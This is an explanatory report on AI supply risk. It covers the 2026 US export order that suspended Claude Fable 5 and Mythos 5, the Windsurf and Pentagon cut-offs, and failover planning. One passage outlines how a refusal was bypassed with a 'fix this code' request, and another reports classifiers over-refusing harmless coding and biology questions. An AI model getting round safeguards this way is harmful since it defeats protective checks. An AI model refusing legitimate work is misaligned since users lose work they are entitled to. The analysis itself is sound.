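Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country, but they also cover "deemed exports", in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. Lutnick's letter restricted both. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to a Bloomberg report republished in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered a bank in Frankfurt, a Canadian engineer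 on a work visa in Chicago, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An API key identifies the paying account but doesn't show who is using the model. If a software firm in Ohio has 300 employees, Anthropic sees one customer and can't tell which employees hold foreign passports. If the firm runs a chatbot on its website, the people using the model through it could be anywhere. Blocking foreign internet addresses would still have missed foreigners in the United States.

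The research firm Forrester argues in *Total Recall* that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it could have proved that it and its customers were barring everyone else. To prove this, providers would have to collect citizenship details from subscribers and from their customers' employees, and the cloud companies that resell the models would have to apply the same checks. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but the restriction applied in the meantime.

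### What customers saw

Willison, the blogger who had followed Claude's earlier quality problems, recorded the cut-off with a script that greeted Fable 5 through the API about once a minute (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison, 2026). Fable 5 last replied at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time. The next attempt, at 9:59, returned a 404 error and a message that Fable 5 was not available, with advice to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Software that treated this as an ordinary outage and kept retrying would have failed for 18 more days.

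In Claude's own applications, sessions running on Fable 5 ended in errors, while new sessions started on Opus 4.8. Anthropic had announced the suspension on Claude's status page at 8:50 p.m., about an hour before Willison lost access, and rated it "minor", according to IsDown's copy of the notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Buying the model from another seller did not help, because the order applied to the model itself, regardless of whose machines it ran on. Amazon revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a copy of Amazon's notice. The web-hosting company Vercel suspended Fable 5 for all users of its gateway and told them in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return. Netlify, a competitor of Vercel,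 warned in an update to *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026) that requests through its gateway would fail until Anthropic restored access.

Some products had no automatic fallback. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, offered Fable 5 in a chat assistant, and everyone who selected that model got an error. GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026), describes sustained high error rates in the services behind the assistant until engineers removed the model. Users then had to choose another model by hand.

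The consultancy Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to an older Claude model, and to pause any work that could not tolerate weaker answers or different safety behaviour (*Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, 2026).

### The security argument

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not describe the flaw that had prompted the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* raised another risk, that China could try to copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. A senior White House official told Politico that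 officials had acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

The government says it did more than repeat Amazon's warning. A US official said the government had run its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a congressional committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

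Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. According to Forrester, the security researcher Katie Moussouris described the bypass as a request to "fix this code", made after Fable 5 had refused to review the code for security problems. Reuters reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. If a Chinese model could already do what Amazon's researchers had shown, withholding Fable 5 because of that demonstration protected very little.

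A better argument for the order is that a later bypass might reach the abilities of Mythos, since Fable 5 is Mythos with filters in front of it. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. It also says that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible, and that someone will eventually find one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Girnus alongside critics who saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a link that Sacks denied.

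Anthropic has the better evidence on the particular flaw, because it named the models it had tested and many outside experts agreed, although it had an obvious interest in the result. Amazon's demonstration could not settle the harder question of whether a company should be selling a filtered version of so capable a model.

### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained barred, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by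 the models.

| Customers | When access returned |
|---|---|
| Approved US organisations using Mythos 5 | Between 26 and 30 June |
| Users of Fable 5 on Claude's website, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Anthropic's API | 1 July |
| Users of Fable 5 through Vercel's gateway | 1 July |
| Users of Fable 5 through Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft | Soon after 1 July |
| Other Glasswing partners using Mythos 5, including foreign ones | Still under discussion with the government on 30 June |

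A business that bought Claude only through one of the large clouds therefore waited longer than one that bought it directly. Under new limits, individual subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. Anthropic later extended the period to 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

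### A stricter filter in front of the same model

During the suspension, Anthropic changed the classifiers that screen Fable 5's requests and answers, but did not retrain the model. The classifiers block requests that look harmful or ambiguous, as well as some that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more ordinary work. Fable 5 had launched with a wider margin than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic says that Amazon's technique had only got Fable 5 to do a task within that margin.

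The new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks something, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

Customers on other routes could not rely on this switch. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told Vercel's customers to list their own fallback models, which the gateway would try in order whenever Anthropic refused a request. Without a list, a blocked request could go unanswered.

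Anthropic's announcement gives no rate for these false alarms, but even a low one would matter to AI agents, which send many requests to finish one job. Suppose that the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and that an agent makes 50 requests while fixing a bug. The chance that at least one of them goes to Opus 4.8 is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Most of the blocked requests would also be harmless. If 20 requests in 100,000 were harmful and the classifier caught all of them, it would also block about 1,000 harmless ones, or roughly 98% of everything it blocked.

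Some users complained within days that Fable 5 had got worse, citing refusals of basic biology questions and restrictions on coding. Anthropic acknowledged the coding problem and promised to reduce it in the following weeks. A company that had tested Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June needed to test it again, although the model and its name were the same. The stricter filter and the cost of credits may partly explain why developers in Hua's study of GitHub, described earlier, used Fable 5 so little after it returned.

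### How much damage the suspension did

Forrester thought substantial harm to businesses was unlikely, because most had not yet built anything important on models released three days earlier. Gartner also judged the immediate effect limited. Hua found that developers' output held steady, which is consistent with both assessments.

The suspension harmed some customers more. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government to overturn the order. Mythos 5 had fewer users than Fable 5, but they were using it to defend critical systems, and Axios reports that losing it had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. How much defensive work these users lost is unknown.

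Customers may also have had no claim for compensation. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that an 18-day suspension is longer than the outages for which providers usually give service credits, but shorter than the absences that might let a customer end the contract. The firm recommends clauses that deal specifically with government action, including how quickly the provider must help the customer move to another model.

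The timing was lucky. Models typically last about 16 months, so if a government order were equally likely to arrive on any day of a model's life, it would have less than a one in a hundred chance of arriving in the first three days. Orders may be more likely soon after a release, when researchers search hardest for weaknesses, but an order that came after a year would affect customers who had built products, prompts and staff routines around the model. The bank in the earlier example would have had no approved model for the whole suspension unless it already had a fallback.

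The order also left every other Claude model running, including Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offered as the substitute.

### The reaction abroad

European politicians paid less attention to the lost work than to the power the order had demonstrated. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, argued in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that a feared "kill switch", the ability to turn off a foreign country's digital services remotely, had become real. It cited two precedents. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions in 2025. Those measures targeted a specific country and a specific person, whereas the June order affected ordinary customers in allied countries.

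The council did not expect the United States to cut off office software or cloud hosting on a large scale or for long. It recommended that every organisation keep a current risk assessment. It also recommended that European governments favour European suppliers, build more computing capacity and fund their own research on advanced models. It warned that running American services in France would not prevent a cut-off, though it might help in negotiations. Amazon's withdrawal of Fable 5 in every region at once supports that warning. The council conceded in a footnote that the most advanced models do not yet necessarily bring significant productivity gains.

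*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) includes other reactions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that those who control infrastructure can cut others off from it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, treated the issue as a matter of national defence. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and the UK. Al Carns, a British MP, correctly said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, though few hospitals can have come to depend on it in three days.

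On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed a package on technological sovereignty. The package is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, though only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questioned whether matching the largest American models would justify the cost and suggested smaller, more efficient ones.

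Forrester was sceptical of just replacing an American supplier with a European or Chinese one, since each is subject to its own government. It recommended that businesses be able to move work between providers and keep foreign providers or locally run models as a backup. A supplier in a second country helps a customer only if the same order can't stop both suppliers.

### The rules for the next order

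Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence. Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The export-control expert cited by Reuters said that the Commerce Department had never used the 2018 law's power over emerging technologies in this way.

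Lawyers doubt that the power extends to hosted models, which stay on the provider's machines. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that authority now. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the military-intelligence concern a factual basis, but it found no precedent for a restriction on every foreign person in every country. Legion LegalTech's suit could have tested the government's authority, but the withdrawal of the order may have left the court with nothing to overturn.

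Under the letter of 30 June, Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Those commitments were to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on release standards. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for a new order and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal for Anthropic or its customers.

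Other providers fall under a voluntary system that President Trump created by executive order on 2 June. Developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to approved partners, on 26 June, and released it widely only after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the threat of export controls makes such requests hard to refuse. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner reports in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still secret in mid-October, so customers could not tell which models it covered.

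Testing before release could make any disruption happen before customers depend on the model. But Anthropic says the government had tested Fable 5 and explicitly approved its release, and the order still came three days later. An administration official countered that the company had known a bypass was possible and released the model anyway. The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was.

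Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for scoring bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. The scale would make another ordered withdrawal less likely only if the government also used it, which the proposal does not require.

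BIS's formal rule on remote access, issued in November 2026, covers advanced chips and servers, but the bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026) does not mention access to models. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

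## Customers cut off one at a time

A provider can stop serving one customer while its models work normally for everyone else. A government can also forbid its own agencies and contractors to use a provider. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic cut most of the capacity it sold to Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool. In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, banned Claude from its systems.

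### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf makes a code editor that lets customers choose among models from several providers. In early May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. When Anthropic released Claude 4 later that month, it gave rival coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot direct access but did not give Windsurf the same access, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025).

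At the start of June, Anthropic also cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude* quotes Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, as saying the company had "less than five days of notice". Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model for everyone.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. He said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also cited limited computing resources. Windsurf was still independent at the time, and OpenAI never bought it.

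Windsurf replied that it had been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry". Its notice, now on the website of its later owner as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), describes the emergency measures:

- Windsurf bought Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but could not find enough in a few days to meet demand.
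- It removed direct access to the affected models for free and trial users.
- It cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage customers to switch.
- It let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, which some developers found more expensive and complicated.

Anthropic was therefore still willing to sell Claude to Windsurf's users, but not to sell it in bulk through Windsurf.

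OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed on 11 July, and three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it had bought what remained of Windsurf. On 16 July, about six weeks after the cut-off, all of Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had been adding capacity in the meantime, but the timing suggests that Windsurf's ownership mattered more than a shortage of chips.

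Windsurf vice president Akshat Agarwal told TechTalks, in *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025), that usage had not dropped significantly, although the missing models were users' main complaint. Windsurf published no figures, and it had reason to play down its losses because it had just changed owners. Its new chief executive, Jeff Wang, made repairing relations with Anthropic a priority. He also saw an advantage in not building models, because Windsurf could move to whichever provider was best, according to Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025).

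### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic built special versions for them, called Claude Gov, which they accessed through other companies' platforms. On one of these platforms, the Maven Smart System, the software company Palantir used Claude to help sort and analyse intelligence. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

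The dispute was over Anthropic's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

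Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also said he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, refused on 26 February. This account comes from the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

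At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon itself needed more time to stop using Claude. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That made the deadline 2 September. The department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

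### Two rulings on the same label

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts disagreed.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First decision | Late March: blocked the ban for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
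| Main decision | 27 August: ruled for Anthropic | 25 September: upheld the label, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had secret access to models running in military systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. But Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI vendor, so even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.

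The Washington court gave more weight to the military's judgement. In April, during the war with Iran, it said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In September two of the three judges held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

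On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

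For now, the label still binds the Pentagon's contractors. In April, after the first round of rulings, MeriTalk explained that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. A manufacturer that sells parts to both the air force and commercial airlines would have to keep Claude out of only its air force work. If its engineers work on both, dropping Claude altogether may be easier. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing that, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A business can therefore lose a provider because of that provider's dispute with one of the business's customers.

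### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, a month longer than planned. It had signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic in July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But it had not prepared the other companies' models to take over. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model".

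In early June, three months after the removal order, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By 26 August it had removed 90% of Anthropic's products and now expected to finish in late September, according to BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (2026). On 10 September Michael again put the figure at about 90%, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Either the last tenth was hard to move or the figure was a rough guess. Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

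On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The report came 213 days after the removal order, which had allowed 180 days. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, says the removal was late because Claude was part of so many systems.

Accounts of particular systems are harder to reconcile. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But former military personnel and contractors told the BBC that people were still using Claude to analyse data a week before the announcement, according to Hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). They may have meant systems other than Maven.

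Officials and contractors described the change as painless. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Both men had reasons to present the switch as a success. The Pentagon has published no error rates, costs or staff hours for the old and new systems, so outsiders can't check what it lost.

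One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, GenAI.mil, which could not then run custom agents or read a user's email, so the comparison is little evidence about the replacement models themselves. The portal had added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini only on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

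Most businesses would switch faster than the Pentagon. Classified work requires vetted suppliers, and Anthropic's top-secret clearance had taken 18 months. The Pentagon could also keep using Claude during the move, so it had less reason to hurry. The developers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had no such overlap and changed models within a day, but they only had to select another model in a tool that already offered it. A company that has built a model into dozens of systems is closer to the Pentagon's position. If it needed even 60 days to replace the model and got five days' notice, as Windsurf did, it would have no tested replacement for 55 days.

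### The powers that providers keep

Providers reserve several powers to cut off a customer. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. According to Lin's order, Anthropic's policy covers "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Anthropic can enforce some limits on its commercial service with safety filters, but it had no such control over Claude Gov. The restrictions on the Pentagon were "purely contractual", and Anthropic could not see how the department used the model.

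Automatic enforcement can also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for that work.

A provider can also cut a customer off by restricting capacity. The customer may have an open account and a valid key but still be unable to buy enough of the model to run its business. Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use each minute, can have the same effect. For example, the lowest listed tier for GPT-6 Astra allows 1 million tokens a minute, which is enough for 250 requests of 4,000 tokens each. If the provider reduced that limit to 200,000 tokens, the account would stay open, but the customer could send only 50 such requests a minute.

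Providers also refuse to serve some countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms based in places it does not serve, such as China. A European business could therefore lose Claude because a Chinese company bought it, even if its staff and products stayed the same. Windsurf also lost access over a change of owner, although the change never took place.

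These powers are easiest to justify when someone is misusing a model. If a provider had to give every customer 60 days' notice, a criminal gang could keep using the model to write fraudulent emails for two months. Anthropic justified its restrictions on the Pentagon differently, arguing that the developer knows best where its model fails. The Pentagon answered that the military should decide how to use what it buys, within the law. Anthropic can judge Claude's reliability better than most customers can, but surveillance also raises the question of what the law should allow, and a developer has no special authority on that.

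Scarce computing capacity gives providers another reason to choose among customers. In April 2026 Anthropic told Fortune that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry". If a provider can handle 100 requests a second but receives 125 and accepts them on a first-come basis, a fifth of all requests fail, and retries make the overload worse. Per-customer limits let the provider keep most customers working and stop one very large customer from crowding out the rest.

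Neither argument explains why Windsurf got only a few days' notice. Anthropic may have worried that Claude's output would reach OpenAI through Windsurf, as The Decoder suggested, but Kaplan did not give that as a reason. Anthropic also sold Claude Code, which competed with Windsurf's product. Outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the decision, and neither can a customer in Windsurf's position. A contract could allow immediate suspension for misuse but require months of continued service when the provider ends the relationship for business reasons. The Pentagon got that kind of transition because it could order Anthropic to keep supplying Claude.

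## What organisations do to keep working

The Pentagon had three other AI providers when it banned Claude, but had not prepared their models to take over. Businesses run a similar risk when they pay two providers but have never moved live work from one to the other.

### What firms say they have in place

In early 2026, Zapier, which sells software that links business applications to models from many providers, polled 542 American executives and other decision-makers at organisations that paid at least one AI supplier. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) reports that 44% used several suppliers to spread the risk, and 42% had contingency plans for outages or changes in price or contract. If their main supplier's service ended the next day, 47% expected at least one important business function to stop working properly. Another 27% relied on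 AI suppliers for most or all of their operations.

These executives were more confident about switching than their experience justified. Of all respondents, 89% thought they could change suppliers within four weeks, and 54% within five working days. Two-thirds had already tried, but only 42% of those who had tried found the move smooth. The other 58% said it failed or took much more effort than they expected. Zapier benefits when firms worry about depending on one supplier, but a more neutral sponsor would probably have found a gap between plans and experience too.

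A smooth migration is also much slower than a failover. Only 13% thought they could switch in a single day, which would still have been too slow for the three-hour Claude outage of 3 September. Four weeks is enough for most retirements, but in June 2026 Anthropic posted its notice about an hour before customers lost access to Claude Fable 5.

Other surveys count firms that have changed models or use several, which is easier to measure than readiness. Dataiku, another software company that sells AI tools, reports that 55% of chief information officers had switched language models at least once, mainly to cut costs. A firm that switches to save money can choose when to do it and test the new model first, which may not be possible when a provider fails. Figures from a16z's survey imply that at least 22% of large companies used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in production, though perhaps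 for different jobs.

Recovery plans often leave AI out, so a firm that can restore lost files may still have no plan for when a model becomes unavailable. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports the results of a survey of IT and security leaders by Keepit, which sells data backup. About 90% of organisations had evaluated a large-scale data recovery at least once, but only 32% tested their plans monthly. More than half (52%) doubted that their plans covered failures involving AI agents.

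Some companies have published records of their failovers. AurInfer Labs, whose services include an AI gateway, told customers on 1 March 2026 that it was investigating a fault. Twenty minutes later it reported that it had redirected requests for OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS models to another model, and it closed the incident 16 minutes after that, according to Pingoru's *AurInfer Labs incident* (2026). On 4 April all the Gemini models AurInfer offered had problems. The company again redirected requests but warned of slower answers and partial failures, and the incident stayed open for about three hours, according to Pingoru's copy of those notices.

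The US government's order of June 2026 gave European firms a particular reason to reconsider their suppliers, but many resisted moving to local ones. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* bases this on experts and company statements, so the share of firms that resisted is unknown. The German software company SAP wrote in June that "fully localized infrastructure may be neither feasible nor desirable". Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, said most European businesses put productivity and performance first. Zach Meyers, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, thought the companies had a point but countered that European suppliers can't grow and become efficient without customers.

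Several large firms use more than one supplier. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen along with American and European ones. Renault has worked with Google, Microsoft, the French company Mistral and DeepSeek. This makes them less vulnerable to an order from one government, though neither company has said how quickly it could move a particular job from one supplier to another.

### What each measure covers

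A gateway decides when to give up on a provider. It can apply three rules:

- A timeout sets how long the gateway waits for an answer.
- A retry limit sets how many times it repeats a failed request.
- A circuit breaker stops sending requests to a service after repeated failures, then tries an occasional request to see whether the service has recovered.

Retry limits have to account for every layer that retries. If an application tries each question three times and the gateway tries each of those requests three times, one question can become nine requests. OpenAI reported that retries temporarily increased traffic during an incident that affected ChatGPT and parts of Codex.

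These rules help with a brief fault, but in a longer one the gateway has to send the work elsewhere. The simplest option, which Neural Inverse chose, is to use the same model from a second seller. This lets a firm keep its prompts and most of its tests, but a second seller would not have helped with Fable 5.

A model from a second provider covers more kinds of failure, but it gives different answers and needs its own tests, contract and security review. The two providers may still share a data centre or a cloud, as Anthropic and the maker of Grok do in Memphis.

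A firm can download the files of an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where nobody else can retire or silently alter it. Digital Applied's *Do Not Single-Source Your AI* (2026), a guide that a digital agency wrote during the Fable 5 suspension, names three open-weight models, all released within about ten days, as possible fallbacks. But renting an open-weight model from a host carries the same risks as any hosted model, as AurInfer's GPT OSS failure illustrates. Running a fallback privately requires machines that stand idle most of the time. A firm that rents machines only in an emergency has to wait for them to start and load the model, and in a widespread outage other customers may have taken them all.

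The remaining options are to queue requests or do the work by hand. A queue stores requests until the model is available again, which suits overnight document processing but not a customer waiting in a chat. Staff can only do the work by hand if they still know the job and have up-to-date instructions and access to the right records. Tauschek advises companies to keep standard templates, ordinary search tools and drafts outside the provider's systems, so people can carry on where the AI stopped.

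| Measure | Outage | Silent change | Retirement | Withdrawal | Individual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway rules alone | Brief faults only | No | No | No | No |
| Same model, second seller | Yes, unless the sellers share the fault | Sometimes | Sometimes adds a few months | No | Yes, if the seller has capacity |
| Second provider's model | Yes, unless both fail together | Once someone notices | Yes | Yes, unless one order covers both | Yes |
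| Open-weight model on the firm's own machines | Yes | Once someone notices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Queue | Yes, for work that can wait | No | No | Rarely | Brief limits only |
| Manual work | At lower volume | Once someone notices | For a time | For a time | For a time |

Silent changes are the hardest to guard against because they produce no errors for a circuit breaker to count. The firm has to find the problem with its own tests before a backup can help.

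### One request through a failover

Suppose the shop's chatbot sends Claude five questions a second and normally gets each answer in three seconds. Its gateway waits up to eight seconds for a reply and retries once after a short pause. After ten failures in a row, its circuit breaker sends all questions to a GPT model. Claude stops answering at 10:00:00.

- 10:00:01: A customer asks where a parcel is, and the gateway sends the question to Claude.
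- 10:00:09: Eight seconds have passed without a reply. The gateway gives up and pauses before a retry.
- 10:00:10: The tenth failure in a row trips the circuit breaker. The gateway skips the retry and sends the question to the backup.
- 10:00:13: The customer gets an answer, nine seconds later than usual.
- 10:01:10: The gateway sends Claude a test request, and it repeats this every minute.
- 13:00:10: A test succeeds. The gateway gradually moves traffic back.

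About 50 customers, those who asked in the first ten seconds, would notice a delay of eight or nine seconds. Later customers would get an answer in the usual three seconds. Without the circuit breaker, every customer would wait about 17 seconds, for two failed attempts and the pause, before the backup received the question. Over three hours, that would affect 54,000 questions.

The timeline assumes that the backup works, but it may not. For example, the GPT model may reply in a format that the shop's program can't read. Saved test requests would catch this only if the shop had run them on the backup too.

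The backup may also refuse some of the traffic. If each question uses 4,000 tokens, the shop needs 1.2 million tokens a minute, but an account on the lowest listed tier for GPT-6 Astra gets 1 million, so one question in six would fail. A higher limit solves only part of the problem, because providers also monitor how quickly traffic rises. On OpenAI's faster, more expensive service, some requests may drop to the standard speed if the service is performing poorly and a customer's traffic is rising too quickly, according to the company's *Fast mode FAQ*. OpenAI advises customers who change models to move their traffic over a few hours, but a circuit breaker moves it in seconds. During a competitor's outage, many customers would be switching at the same time.

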